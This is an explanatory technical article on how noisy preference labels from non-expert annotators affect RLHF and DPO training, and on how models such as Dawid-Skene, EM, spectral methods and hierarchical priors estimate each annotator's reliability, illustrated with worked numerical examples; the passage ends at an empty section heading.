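# Estimating how reliable non-expert annotators are from noisy preference labels

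## Preference labels and the noise in them

Developers train many AI systems on human comparisons. An annotator reads two outputs and labels one as better, and training then makes outputs of the preferred kind more likely. Most annotators are not experts in what they judge, and many of their labels are wrong. Researchers have therefore built statistical models that estimate both how reliable each annotator is and which outputs are better. The best known, the Dawid-Skene model, uses only the labels. Such models assume that every comparison has a correct answer that nobody observes, called the true preference. An annotator's reliability is the probability that their label matches the true preference. How far to trust a reliability estimate depends considerably on why annotators give wrong labels.

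### From a comparison to a trained model

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) takes an example from PRISM, a dataset of people's judgements on chatbot replies. A user asked who the president of South Africa is. The model Flan-T5-XXL answered only "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 said it was Cyril Ramaphosa as of its last update and advised the user to check a recent source. The annotator preferred GPT-4's reply. That choice is a preference label, which the training set stores as a question, a chosen reply and a rejected reply.

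Many labelling interfaces collect more than a binary choice, for instance by using a five-point scale with a tie in the middle or an eight-point scale that forces a choice. But according to Lambert's *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, almost everyone reduces the answers to chosen and rejected before training. This usually discards how strongly the annotator felt.

Such labels are typically used in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers first fine-tune a language model on good example answers. They then train a reward model, a network that scores replies, so that its scores predict the labels. Finally, they adjust the language model to produce replies that score highly, with a penalty for drifting too far from the fine-tuned version.

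The link between scores and labels is the Bradley-Terry model of 1952. If reply A has score s(A) and reply B has score s(B), then

P(annotator prefers A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s(A) − s(B)))).

Suppose A scores 2.0 and B scores 0.5. The difference is 1.5, which the formula converts to an 82% chance that A wins. A difference of 0 gives 50%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. Scores of 102 and 100.5 would also give 82%, so comparisons can only determine the differences between scores. Training adjusts the scores to make the observed labels as probable as possible, by minimising the average of −log P(chosen reply wins).

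Direct preference optimisation (DPO), introduced in 2023, does not need a separate reward model. Once a language model has fully optimised the penalised objective of RLHF, the score of a reply equals τ × log(its probability now / its probability after fine-tuning), plus a term that depends only on the question. Here τ is the strength of the penalty. The extra term cancels in the difference between the scores of two replies to the same question, so developers can use these log-ratios, multiplied by τ, as the scores in the Bradley-Terry formula and train the language model directly on the labels. If training has doubled the probability of the chosen reply and halved that of the rejected one, and τ is 0.1, the implied score difference is 0.1 × log 4, or about 0.14. *Two Minds Better Than One* (2025) therefore describes DPO as a reparameterised reward model, and DPO interprets labels in the same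 way as the Bradley-Terry model.

Neither method has a term for who gave the label. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) says that standard DPO treats every label as ground truth. The usual reward-model loss gives every label the same weight. The Bradley-Terry formula does allow the lower-scored response to win sometimes, and in the example above it gives B an 18% chance. But that probability depends only on the two scores, so it is the same whether the label comes from a careful specialist or from someone clicking at random.

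A wrong label can also influence the model more than a correct one. In the example, the loss is 0.20 for a label of A and 1.70 for a label of B. The size of the gradient with respect to the score difference is proportional to the probability the model gave to the outcome that was not chosen, so an accidental click on B would have about four and a half times the influence of a correct label for A.

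### Why most annotators are not experts

Choosing between two answers is much easier than writing a good one, which is Lambert's main reason for collecting comparisons. People who could not have written either answer can therefore do the work, and large datasets are hard to label without them. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) used more than 6,400 annotators from 77 countries and regions to label 40,476 comparisons, with three to five labels on each. Annotators needed relevant degrees for the science questions and software experience for the programming ones, but the general questions, which made up the largest part of the dataset, had no such requirement.

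Using experts instead is labor-intensive. Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, recruited 16 people with at least a master's degree to compare long research reports. They had over 5,000 pairs and wanted at least three judgements on each, which comes to an average of more than 900 pairs per expert.

For some questions, though, ordinary people are the right authority. In *PrivacyAlign*, Tamber, Puri and colleagues (2026) asked 599 annotators from the crowdwork platform Prolific whether an AI agent's message gave away too much private information. They argue that human judgement partly defines what a privacy violation is, and it is not obvious what an expert would add.

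### Four sources of disagreement

Two annotators who see the same pair may differ because one of them was careless. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) treats this as a moral hazard problem, since the annotator has to put in the effort and the company cannot directly observe the quality of the resulting work. Asking annotators for written reasons is a limited safeguard, because people may justify choices they never made. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) had 50 people choose between chatbot replies and then, on some trials, showed them the reply they had rejected as if they had chosen it. They failed to notice in 91% of 200 such trials, and many went on to defend the reply they had rejected. Their reasons were similar in length and timing to the ones they gave for their real choices.

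Careful reading does not prevent errors that come from a lack of knowledge. An annotator who believes that Zuma is still president may read both replies attentively and pick the wrong one, and so will others with the same outdated belief.

Close calls also add noise. The cleanest evidence comes from asking the same person twice. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated 75 comparisons after three days, with their earlier answers hidden. They were judging replies to their own questions, so they didn't have to guess at another person's values or expertise. They preferred the same reply again 68.0% of the time. The figure was 73.9% for choices they had first marked "much better" and 58.6% for "slightly better", not far above the 50% expected by chance. The sample is small, but one would expect people to be less consistent when the choice is closer.

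Finally, annotators may want different things. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user struggling with a loss. Some people prefer a reply that draws on the user's faith and others prefer a secular one, and neither group has made a mistake. Much disagreement is about more ordinary matters of taste. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined disputed pairs from two datasets by hand. Length played a part in 38% of those from MultiPref and 44% of those from HelpSteer2, while factual errors and broken outputs played a part in 14% and 24%. The categories overlap, and the researchers had to infer the causes, but they attribute most disagreement to individual preference. A later section discusses whether such disagreement should count as noise.

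The distinction matters for modelling because each source leaves a different pattern in the data. Careless annotators make errors across all topics. Errors from ignorance cluster by topic, and many annotators tend to give the same wrong answer. Close calls are a property of the pair being compared, so they affect every annotator, while differences in values split annotators into groups with different preferences. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) makes a related distinction between random and systematic variation, where only systematic variation has a structure that a model can learn.

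### What agreement rates measure

Dataset papers seldom report how many labels are wrong, since they have no answer key. They report agreement between annotators, often as a kappa statistic, which corrects for chance agreement: kappa = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance). If two annotators agree on 70% of pairs and the two options are equally popular, chance agreement is 50% and kappa is 0.2 / 0.5, or 0.4. On a graded scale, a weighted kappa also counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones.

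MultiPref is unusually informative because it keeps four separate labels for each pair, two from crowdworkers and two from screened experts. In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) found that the two experts disagreed on 50.1% of pairs, with ties allowed as an answer.

| Dataset | Agreement | Selection behind the figure | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | weighted kappa 0.268 | none | Zhang and colleagues |
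| HelpSteer2 | weighted kappa 0.389 | none | Zhang and colleagues |
| HH-RLHF | 63%, researchers against annotators | none stated | Wu |
| PrivacyAlign | 78.1%, kappa 0.606 | AI judges had already agreed by majority on a winner | Tamber and colleagues |
| HelpSteer3-Preference | weighted kappa 0.890 | only the three most similar labels kept | Wang and colleagues |

Differences in selection, shown in the selection column, explain much of the spread. Wang and colleagues computed the 0.890 after discarding outlying labels and then removing whole comparisons on which even the remaining three labels differed widely. The figure therefore describes the filtered data and is a poor guide to how often two new annotators would agree. *HelpSteer2* (2024) documents a similar jump within one dataset, where kappa for helpfulness ratings rose from 0.465 to 0.706 after quality control. In PrivacyAlign, annotators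 could also revise their answers after reading an AI-written comparison of the two messages, which may have increased their agreement.

Even an unfiltered agreement rate is not an error rate. Suppose each comparison has a true preference, there are two options, and two annotators with reliabilities a and b make unrelated mistakes. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

P(agree) = ab + (1 − a)(1 − b).

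Two annotators who are each right 80% of the time agree on 68% of pairs, so they disagree on 32% while each mislabels 20%. Two annotators who are right 95% and 70% of the time also agree on exactly 68%. The agreement rate between two annotators is therefore not enough to distinguish these cases, which requires the pattern of agreement among three or more.

The assumption that annotators' mistakes are unrelated is also fragile, because annotators who share a misconception will agree on the wrong answer. Jha looked at the 2,885 MultiPref comparisons where the two experts agreed with each other and so did the two crowdworkers. The two groups chose opposite winners in 9.2% of them. If those comparisons have a true preference, one group was unanimously wrong on each. But if the groups want different things and there is no true preference, they would still have disagreed even if every annotator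 were perfectly reliable.

### Flagged labels in HH-RLHF

HH-RLHF is a widely used set of comparisons that the AI company Anthropic released in 2022. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, report that 125,334 of 321,600 HH-RLHF samples, or 38.97%, are potentially noisy. The figure was 47.77% for SHP, a dataset built from Reddit votes, and 3.58% for HelpSteer.

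They used Cleanlab, an open-source tool for finding label errors. Cleanlab starts with a classifier that predicts labels from content, and each item's prediction comes from a version of the classifier that was not trained on that item. The threshold for each class is the average probability the classifier gives that class among items labeled with it. Cleanlab flags an item as possibly mislabeled when its predicted probability for another class exceeds that class's threshold. For example, if replies labeled "good" have an average predicted probability of 0.62 for "good", Cleanlab flags a reply labeled "bad" whose predicted probability for "good" is 0.70.

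A flag therefore means that a label and a classifier disagree, and the classifier may be wrong. When the classifier can barely predict the labels, as happens with close calls and differences in taste, both thresholds are near 0.5 and tiny differences determine which items exceed them. The share of flagged items can then approach half even if every label is correct. Errors that the classifier has learned are not flagged.

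Pan and colleagues score single replies in HH-RLHF. Their count of 321,600 is exactly twice the 160,800 comparisons in the dataset's training portion, which suggests that they counted each reply separately. If so, a good reply that lost to a better one would look mislabelled even though the comparison was right.

Still, some of the disputed labels do seem to be errors. *RLTHF* (2025) reversed the 25% of HH-RLHF labels that a trained model disagreed with, and DPO then gave a larger improvement than it did with the original labels. Part of the gain may have come from consistency, since labels that match one model's predictions are more consistent and so easier to learn. If researchers and annotators were equally reliable and made unrelated mistakes, their 63% agreement would mean that each was wrong about 24% of the time. An error rate near 25% is therefore a more defensible guess than 39%.

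### What added noise does to trained models

Since nobody knows the true error rate, experimenters usually add errors of their own and measure the effect. Early results were fairly reassuring at lower noise rates. In *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (2024), adding ten percentage points of noise lowered performance by less than ten points when the noise rate was below 30%, but could lower it by 20 to 30 points when the rate was above 40%. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) found an even smaller effect on a planning task, where a DPO-trained model's win rate against a fixed opponent fell from 83.0% to 79.6% as the flip rate rose from 10% to 30%.

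Newer measurements show a steeper decline. *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (2026) compared DPO-trained models with their fine-tuned starting points in four settings. The DPO-trained models won 72% to 85% of comparisons with no added flips, 65% to 80% with 20% of the labels flipped, and 55% to 70% with 40% flipped. The flip rates in such experiments don't include errors in the original labels. If 25% of the original labels are wrong, flipping a random 20% of all labels raises the error rate to 35% rather than 45%, because some flips correct existing errors.

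Label noise can harm a reward model without changing its accuracy much. Wu trained two reward models on HH-RLHF with between 0% and 50% of the labels swapped. Swapping 10% lowered accuracy by 0.9 percentage points, a drop few quality checks would catch. But the average score gap between chosen and rejected replies halved at a swap rate of about 16% in the smaller model and 33% in the larger one.

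If a fraction e of labels flips at random, a reply that should win with probability p wins with probability e + (1 − 2e)p. In the Bradley-Terry model, a score difference of 1.5 gives p = 0.82. With e = 0.2, that probability falls to 0.69 and the fitted score difference shrinks to 0.8. The better reply still wins more often, so the ranking doesn't change. With enough data, random noise of this sort mostly averages out. In a simulation in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), 33.6% of 300,000 labels differed from their noiseless versions, and performance still improved with more comparisons along much the same curve.

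*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports that a reward model scored 0.804 on RewardBench, a standard test, with 25% of its training labels randomised, and 0.757 with 50% randomised. With two options, a random label is right about half the time, so randomising half the labels is roughly comparable to flipping a quarter of them.

Errors that follow a pattern are worse than random ones because more data reinforces them. The 2024 study of noise rates found little difference between the three types of noise it tested, but later results differ. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) flipped labels according to the length of the replies, which created a false preference for short ones. Once the flip rate reached 20%, Dr.DPO, a variant of DPO designed to withstand noise, did worse than plain DPO. In the four-setting comparison above, where the flips did not depend on length, Dr.DPO held up much better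 than DPO.

Wu's experiments also suggest that errors on close calls are especially harmful. Swapping the 30% of labels with the smallest score gaps nearly destroyed the reward signal, while swapping the 30% with the largest gaps left it mostly intact. This probably overstates the danger, since the experiment reversed all of those close calls and real annotators get some right. Another result from the same study, on using reward models to pick the best of up to 64 replies, is more worrying for developers. With half the labels swapped, the chosen replies were no better than random ones when scored by a reward model trained without swaps, even though the corrupted model's own scores kept rising as the number of candidates grew.

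## Estimating each annotator's accuracy from agreement alone

Developers who collect several labels on each pair can correct errors before training. They usually combine the labels by majority vote, which counts every annotator equally. When some annotators are much more accurate than others, a majority vote can be less accurate than the best annotator alone.

### Weighting votes by known accuracy

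Suppose a developer already knows that annotator A is right on 90% of pairs, and that B and C are each right on 60%. Each pair has two options, and the annotators' mistakes are independent. All three are right on 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 32.4% of pairs. A and exactly one of the others are right on 2 × 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 43.2%, and only B and C are right on 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 3.6%. A majority vote is therefore right on 79.2% of pairs, compared with 90% for A alone.

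Bayes' rule gives a better way to count. Assume that before anyone votes, both options are equally likely to be the better one. A vote for the first option from an annotator with accuracy p is p / (1 − p) times as likely if the first option is better as it is if the second one is. Because the mistakes are unrelated, these ratios multiply across annotators. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so each vote has the weight

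w = log(p / (1 − p)),

and the option with the larger total weight is more probably the better one. A's weight is log 9, or 2.20, while B and C have log 1.5, or 0.41 each. Even together, B and C only reach 0.81, so the weighted vote always follows A and is right 90% of the time. To overrule A would take six unanimous annotators like B, or two whose accuracy is above 75%.

Berend and Kontorovich (2013), in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, credit Nitzan and Paroush (1982) with showing that no other rule makes fewer errors under these assumptions. This is because the weighted vote always picks the answer that is more probable given the votes. The developer can also use the total weight to work out how sure to be of that answer. If B and C both vote against A, the odds in favour of A's answer are 9 / (1.5 × 1.5), or 4 to 1. If all three agree, the odds are about 20 to 1.

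Berend and Kontorovich also prove that the error rate falls roughly exponentially as the sum of (p − ½) × w over all annotators grows. A contributes 0.88 to that sum and B only 0.04. When hiring a large group, then, adding one annotator like A reduces the error rate about as much as adding twenty like B.

An annotator who is right half the time has a weight of zero, and one who is right less often has a negative weight, so their vote counts as evidence for the other option. *Online Mixture of Experts* (2025) likewise notes that reversing the answers of someone who is consistently wrong gives answers that are consistently right. If one option is more likely from the start, we add the logarithm of its prior odds to the sum.

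If the weights were the accuracies themselves instead of their log-odds, A's 0.9 would lose to a combined 1.2 from B and C, and the rule would be a majority vote again. Weights that differ this little may explain a result in *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026), which simulated 12 annotators of very mixed quality. Its reliability-weighted vote did no better than a plain majority when each item had three votes, and the Dawid-Skene model beat it by 3.9 to 7.0 percentage points across the settings tested. The paper attributes this to the model's fuller description of each annotator's errors. But each simulated annotator had one accuracy that applied to both answers, so there was nothing more to describe, and the weights seem a likelier cause.

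In practice, a developer has to estimate the accuracies. One way is to test annotators on gold items, which are comparisons whose correct answer is already known. An annotator who gets five out of five right then has an estimated accuracy of 100% and an infinite weight. Berend and Kontorovich analyse a safer weight for small samples, the estimated accuracy minus one half. It is roughly proportional to the log-odds near 50% and never exceeds 0.5, but it gives an excellent annotator too little weight. Two people with 80% accuracy would outvote one with 99%, by 0.60 to 0.49, whereas under log-odds weights the more accurate annotator would win by 4.60 to 2.77. Alternatively, the developer can add one right and one wrong answer to everyone's record. Five out of five then becomes six out of seven, and the weight is log 6, or 1.79.

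### The Dawid-Skene model

Gold items are expensive, and many preference questions have no answer key. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, had the same problem with patient records. They wanted clinicians' error rates but had no "true" response to check against. In their best-known example, five anaesthetists used a standard form to grade the pre-operative health of 45 patients on a four-point scale. One of the five graded every form three times, several weeks apart, for a total of 315 grades across all five.

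Their model describes how such labels could arise. Each item has a true answer k, and π(k) is the share of items with that answer. Each annotator j has a confusion matrix, whose entry θj(k, l) is the probability that j gives the label l when the true answer is k. The model assumes that an annotator's matrix is the same for every item. It also assumes conditional independence: given an item's true answer, one annotator's label carries no information about another's.

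Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic (2020), in *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings*, refitted the model to the 1979 data. They obtained this confusion matrix for one of the anaesthetists:

| True grade | Gave 1 | Gave 2 | Gave 3 | Gave 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 0.07 | 0.58 | 0.31 | 0.04 |
| 3 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.62 | 0.21 |
| 4 | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.65 |

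A perfect annotator's matrix would have ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. This anaesthetist tended to grade one step too high, and gave a 3 to almost a third of the patients whose true grade was 2. A single accuracy figure would not show this tendency, but someone who knows about it can read a 3 from this anaesthetist as quite possibly a 2.

If the true answer to item i were k, the probability of all the labels on that item would be the product of one entry from each annotator's matrix. Since nobody knows the true answer, the model averages over the possibilities:

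P(labels on item i) = Σk π(k) × Πj θj(k, yij),

where yij is the label that annotator j gave to item i. Multiplying this over all items gives the likelihood, and fitting the model means finding the shares and matrices that make it as large as possible. Annotators do not all have to label every item. In the version for missing data in Stan's *data coding models*, part of the manual for a statistical programming language, only the labels that annotators actually gave enter the product.

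Estimating confusion matrices takes a lot of data. With four grades, each matrix has 12 free entries, so five annotators plus the shares of the four grades come to 63 unknown numbers to estimate from 315 labels. Two-way choices need far less data because a two-by-two matrix has only two free entries, the annotator's accuracy on each true answer. *Regularized Minimax Conditional Entropy for Crowdsourcing* (2015) calls this the two-coin model.

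The two accuracies can differ widely. Pullin and colleagues also fitted data from five dentists who looked for decay on X-rays. One dentist had an estimated accuracy of 99% on healthy teeth and 41% on decayed ones. When this dentist reports decay, the odds of decay rise by a factor of 0.41 / 0.01, or about 41. When the same dentist reports a healthy tooth, the odds of health rise by a factor of only 0.99 / 0.59, or 1.7. With a single accuracy of 70%, the average of the two, either report would raise the odds by a factor of 2.3.

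One number per annotator is often enough for preference labels. *Streaming Bayesian Inference for Crowdsourced Classification* (2019) describes this one-coin model, in which each annotator has the same probability of being correct at all times and on all tasks. If the interface shows the two replies in random order, an annotator usually has no reason to be better at recognising a good reply on the left than on the right, unless they favour one side. The two-coin model can represent that bias because it gives each annotator two accuracies, one for when the left reply is better and one for when the right reply is better. An annotator who always clicks on the left has a probability of 1 of choosing left whichever reply is better, so their votes multiply the likelihood of both possibilities by the same factor and cancel out. The two-coin model can also detect a preference for one of two chatbots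 if the developer codes the labels by chatbot instead of position. Interfaces that allow ties need a three-by-three matrix.

### Fitting the model with EM

Expectation-maximisation (EM) alternates between estimating the confusion matrices and estimating the true answers. It estimates the matrices by counting each annotator's errors against the current estimates of the answers, then uses Bayes' rule to update those estimates, as in the case of known accuracies. A common way to begin is to score each annotator against the majority vote.

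The E-step keeps the current matrices fixed and calculates the probability qi(k) that item i has the true answer k:

qi(k) = π(k) × Πj θj(k, yij) / Σm π(m) × Πj θj(m, yij).

The M-step then keeps those probabilities fixed and counts errors, with each item counting fractionally towards every possible answer:

θj(k, l) = (sum of qi(k) over the items that j labelled l) / (sum of qi(k) over all items that j labelled).

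The new π(k) is the average of qi(k) over all items. With one accuracy per annotator and two equally likely options, the E-step computes the log-odds weighted vote and converts it into a probability. The M-step sets each annotator's accuracy to the average probability that their labels were right.

A small example shows the effect. Three annotators label the same ten pairs. All three agree on four of them. A and B oppose C on another four, A and C oppose B on one, and B and C oppose A on the last. A and B are each in the majority nine times and C six times, so the starting accuracies are 0.9, 0.9 and 0.6. These correspond to odds of 9, 9 and 1.5, which the E-step multiplies or divides according to how each person voted:

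| Votes | Pairs | Odds that the majority is right | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| All agree | 4 | 9 × 9 × 1.5 = 121.5 | 0.9918 |
| A and B against C | 4 | 9 × 9 / 1.5 = 54 | 0.9818 |
| A and C against B | 1 | 9 × 1.5 / 9 = 1.5 | 0.6000 |
| B and C against A | 1 | 9 × 1.5 / 9 = 1.5 | 0.6000 |

In the M-step, A gets credit of 0.9918 for each unanimous pair, 0.9818 for each pair on which C was alone, 0.6 for the pair on which B was alone and 0.4 for the pair on which A was alone. These add up to 8.89 over ten pairs, so A's new accuracy is 0.889, and B's is the same. C gets 0.9918 for each unanimous pair, 0.0182 for each of the four pairs on which C was alone and 0.6 for each of the other two. The total is 5.24, so C's new accuracy is 0.524.

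C's estimate falls so far because the majority vote had counted C's own votes in C's favour. A and B disagreed on two of the ten pairs, so C's vote decided the majority on both. C agreed with A on five of the ten pairs and with B on five, as expected from random guessing. Further rounds take C's estimated accuracy to 0.5 and A's and B's to 0.887, although other values for A and B would fit these ten pairs equally well.

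Dawid and Skene described EM as "a slow but sure way" to reach the maximum-likelihood estimates. Each round raises the likelihood or leaves it unchanged, and the computation grows in proportion to the number of labels. But EM can stop at a local maximum, a solution better than its neighbours but worse than a more distant one. If every annotator starts with an accuracy of 0.5, every answer has a probability of one half, every new accuracy is again 0.5, and EM never moves. Starting from 0.1, 0.1 and 0.4 leads to a mirror image of the solution above, with every answer reversed and the same likelihood. Starting from the majority vote usually avoids this, since it assumes that most annotators are right more often than not.

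### How shared pairs connect annotators

Only pairs that more than one person labelled provide information about accuracy. If only one annotator labelled a pair, their label is consistent with any level of accuracy. When two people label a pair, we can check each person's label against the other's, but how much this tells us depends on how accurate the other person is.

Suppose a fourth annotator, D, shares pairs only with B, and the two agree on 70% of them. That rate alone cannot determine each one's accuracy, since it would be the same if B were 90% accurate and D 75%, or the reverse. The pairs B shares with A and C can help, because they affect B's estimated accuracy, which determines how much B's votes count when EM estimates D's. A and C therefore influence D's estimate even though they share no pairs with D, and so do any errors in B's estimate. A developer who assigns pairs in separate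 batches with only one annotator in common relies heavily on that annotator.

Gold items strengthen such links and are easy to include in EM. The developer fixes the probabilities of the known answers, and the E-step updates the rest. *VGGSounder* (2025), a benchmark in which annotators judged whether a label applied to the sound or the picture of a video clip, used its gold items this way. It also initialised each crowd annotator's confusion matrix from their errors on those items. Better estimates for the people who labelled the gold items then improve the inferred answers to items without a known answer.

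### Reading accuracies from a table of agreements

EM reaches its answer indirectly, through repeated guesses about every item. Spectral methods calculate accuracies directly from how often each pair of annotators agrees. For two equally likely options and one accuracy per annotator, they use a rearrangement of the agreement formula from the previous section:

2 × P(i and j agree) − 1 = (2pi − 1) × (2pj − 1).

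Doubling each rate and subtracting 1 thus makes the agreement between two annotators the product of their accuracies. For example, accuracies of 90%, 80% and 60% become 0.8, 0.6 and 0.2. The first two annotators agree on 74% of pairs, the first and third on 58%, and the second and third on 56%, which become 0.48, 0.16 and 0.12. Someone who sees only these agreement rates can calculate 0.48 × 0.16 / 0.12 = 0.64 and take the square root to recover the first annotator's 0.8, or 90% accuracy. The square root could also be −0.8, so the method has to assume that annotators are mostly better than chance.

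With more annotators there are many such triples, and their estimates differ slightly because of sampling noise. *Ranking and combining multiple predictors without labeled data* (2013) combines them by arranging the covariances between annotators' labels in a square matrix. Each off-diagonal entry should be the product of two numbers, one for each annotator, so these entries should match those of a rank-one matrix. The leading eigenvector of that rank-one matrix gives the annotators' numbers up to a common scale, which is enough to rank them by balanced accuracy, the average of their accuracies on the two true answers. *Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data* (2014) extends the method to estimate the two accuracies separately when the share of each true answer is known. In preference data with a random display order, that share is one half by design.

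When questions have more than two possible answers, pairwise agreement rates are not enough to estimate each annotator's accuracy. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2014), in *Spectral Methods meet EM*, divide the annotators into three groups and average the labels within each group. They estimate a confusion matrix for each group from how the three groups' labels vary together, then compare each person's labels with another group's average to get individual matrices. This only requires each group as a whole to favour the correct answer over any particular wrong one, so some members can be very inaccurate. They use the individual estimates as the starting point for EM and prove that, under conditions on the number of annotators and items, even one round of EM comes close to the best accuracy any method could achieve.

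*Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (Ibrahim, Traganitis and colleagues, 2024) points out that statistics on triples take many labels to estimate accurately. *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) avoids triples by counting how often two annotators give each combination of labels. In its ideal case, for every answer, some annotator never gives it wrongly. The items to which that annotator gives that answer then have a known true answer, so the other annotators' labels on them reveal those annotators' error rates. With a tie option, this would require someone who never calls a clear preference a tie, which is a demanding condition when so many pairs are close.

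Even pairwise agreement is noisy when annotators have few labelled pairs in common. If the first and third people in the example share only 50 pairs, their 58% agreement has a standard error of seven percentage points, so the 0.16 in the calculation could easily have been 0 or 0.3. Any estimate that multiplies or divides by it would change a lot. Spectral methods are therefore most useful when a modest number of annotators have labelled many of the same pairs, and it is safer to use their results as a starting point for EM than as final estimates. Zhang and colleagues note that the basic triple-based approach sometimes does worse in practice than running EM from several random starts and keeping the best result.

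### Priors and partial pooling

Large labelling projects often have the opposite problem, with many annotators who each contributed only a few labels. Maximum likelihood then tends to produce extreme estimates. Pullin and colleagues note that EM often gives probabilities of exactly 0 or 1, including in the original 1979 analysis. An estimate of 0 is dangerous because the likelihood multiplies probabilities. If an annotator's estimated probability of calling a good reply bad is 0, one such label from them rules out the reply being good, whatever the other annotators said.

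Bayesian versions add a prior distribution over each confusion matrix, which acts roughly like a set of imaginary earlier labels. By default, Pullin and colleagues use eight imaginary labels for each true answer, 60% of them correct. An annotator with five real labels, all correct, would have an estimated accuracy of (5 + 4.8) / (5 + 8), or 75%. For two-way choices, the Stan user's guide suggests the equivalent of six imaginary labels, five of them correct, which gives the same annotator 91%. This roughly doubles the weight of the annotator's votes, from 1.12 to 2.30. The choice of prior hardly matters after 200 real labels with 180 correct, when the two estimates are 89% and 90%.

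Developers can also give different annotators different priors. VGGSounder used in-house experts who had no record on the crowd's items, so it gave each expert a prior worth 50 counts of correct labelling. This makes the experts influential from the first round of EM, but it also makes their mistakes hard to detect. With 50 imaginary correct labels, an expert who gets 10 of 20 real items wrong still has an estimated accuracy of 86%.

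The results also depend on how the software uses the prior. A quick fit finds the single most probable set of parameters and treats it as correct. A full Bayesian fit uses Markov chain Monte Carlo, which draws thousands of plausible sets of parameters and averages the inferred answers over them. For one of the 45 patients in the anaesthetist data, the quick fit gave the most likely grade a probability of 98%, whereas the full fit, with the same model and prior, gave it 62%. For 40 of the 45, even the full fit left almost no doubt about the grade, so the extra computation is mainly useful for finding the few items that need rechecking.

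A fixed prior requires somebody to guess how good annotators usually are. A hierarchical model estimates this from the data. It treats each annotator's error rates as draws from a population, and fits the population's average and spread at the same time as the individual rates. The less annotators vary, the further each estimate moves from the person's own record towards the average. Statisticians call this partial pooling. Suppose the fitted population has an average accuracy of 75%, and this average gets about as much weight as ten labels. Someone with four labels, all correct, would then have an estimated accuracy of 82%. Someone who got 190 out of 200 right would have an estimate of 94%, compared with 95% from their own labels alone.

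*Comparing Bayesian Models of Annotation*, by Paun, Carpenter and colleagues, found that partial pooling helps in some conditions and hurts in others. In a dataset on word meanings, 34 annotators had a median of 20 labels each, and all were very accurate. The ordinary Dawid-Skene model predicted held-out labels less well than a model that gave everybody the same confusion matrix, because the differences it fitted between annotators were mostly chance. The hierarchical version predicted better than both, but all three inferred the correct answers equally well, so the gain was in describing the annotators.

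The result was different for a dataset from an online game in which players labelled phrases in texts. Half of the 294 players gave 13 labels or fewer, while one gave 3,395. The ordinary model found the correct label for 94% of items and the hierarchical one for 89%. The hierarchical model's estimates of annotator accuracy also correlated less closely with actual accuracy, at 0.76 compared with 0.88. Paun and colleagues attribute this to the game having two populations, a handful of skilled players who gave most of the labels and many much weaker ones. Because a single average describes neither group, they suggest that a prior with more than one peak might suit such data better.

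### Choosing between the versions

For two-way preference labels, the one-coin model is a sensible starting point because it needs the fewest labels per person. A second accuracy is worth adding if annotators may favour a position or a particular chatbot, and a full confusion matrix is only needed for ties or graded answers. When most annotators have labelled hundreds of shared pairs, plain EM from a majority-vote or spectral start is fast and gives much the same answer as a Bayesian fit. If many have labelled only a few dozen, a hierarchical model is usually better, unless a histogram of agreement rates shows two separate groups. Full Bayesian fitting is most worthwhile when someone will act on an individual estimate, for example by dismissing an annotator, and needs to know how uncertain it is.

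The basic model assumes that an annotator has the same error rates on every item, but someone may judge code well and medical advice badly. No prior can correct for this wrong assumption. *DS-Compatible Log-Linear Reliability with KL-Prox EM* (Koreddi and Sowrupilli, 2026) lets the confusion matrix vary with known features of the item, such as its topic, within an otherwise ordinary EM procedure. This adds parameters, so it needs enough labels from each annotator on each kind of item.

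The Dawid-Skene model also simplifies by treating the truth as a set of separate categories. *AGORA* (2026) analyses the model's use on ratings by AI judges when the underlying quality is continuous, and proves that part of its error then remains however many items there are. Preference labels have a similar problem, because the model records only which reply is better and so gives a mistake on a close call the same weight as a mistake on an obvious one. It also treats every pair as a separate question. If a reply easily wins nine of its ten comparisons, the model doesn't use those wins to infer the answer to the tenth.

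## Reliability models for comparisons that share items

In the Dawid-Skene model, a label on a pair that nobody else labelled carries no information about the annotator. Such a label can be informative if the model gives each item a score and the same items recur in many comparisons. Suppose other annotators prefer reply A to reply B 73% of the time, and B to C 88% of the time. In the Bradley-Terry model, these rates correspond to score gaps of 1 and 2, so A is 3 points above C and a careful annotator should prefer A to C 95% of the time. If only one person labels A against C, and picks C, someone clicking at random would be about ten times as likely to make that choice as a careful annotator.

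Scoring each item also leaves fewer unknowns to estimate than modeling each pair separately. Chen, Jiao and Lin (2016) note in *Bayesian Decision Process for Cost-Efficient Dynamic Ranking via Crowdsourcing* that ranking K items could be treated as K(K − 1)/2 separate classification problems, but that this ignores the dependency between the labels. With 100 items, there are 4,950 pairs but only 99 independent score differences.

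These models assume that the gaps between items add up. If people prefer A to B for its accuracy and B to C for its brevity, the predicted 95% preference for A over C may be wrong, and an honest choice of C will lower the annotator's estimated reliability. Items also have to recur across comparisons, as they do when a few dozen chatbots are compared repeatedly. Many training sets use each reply in only one pair, so a neural reward function has to link the pairs, as the next section describes.

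### Carelessness and poor discrimination

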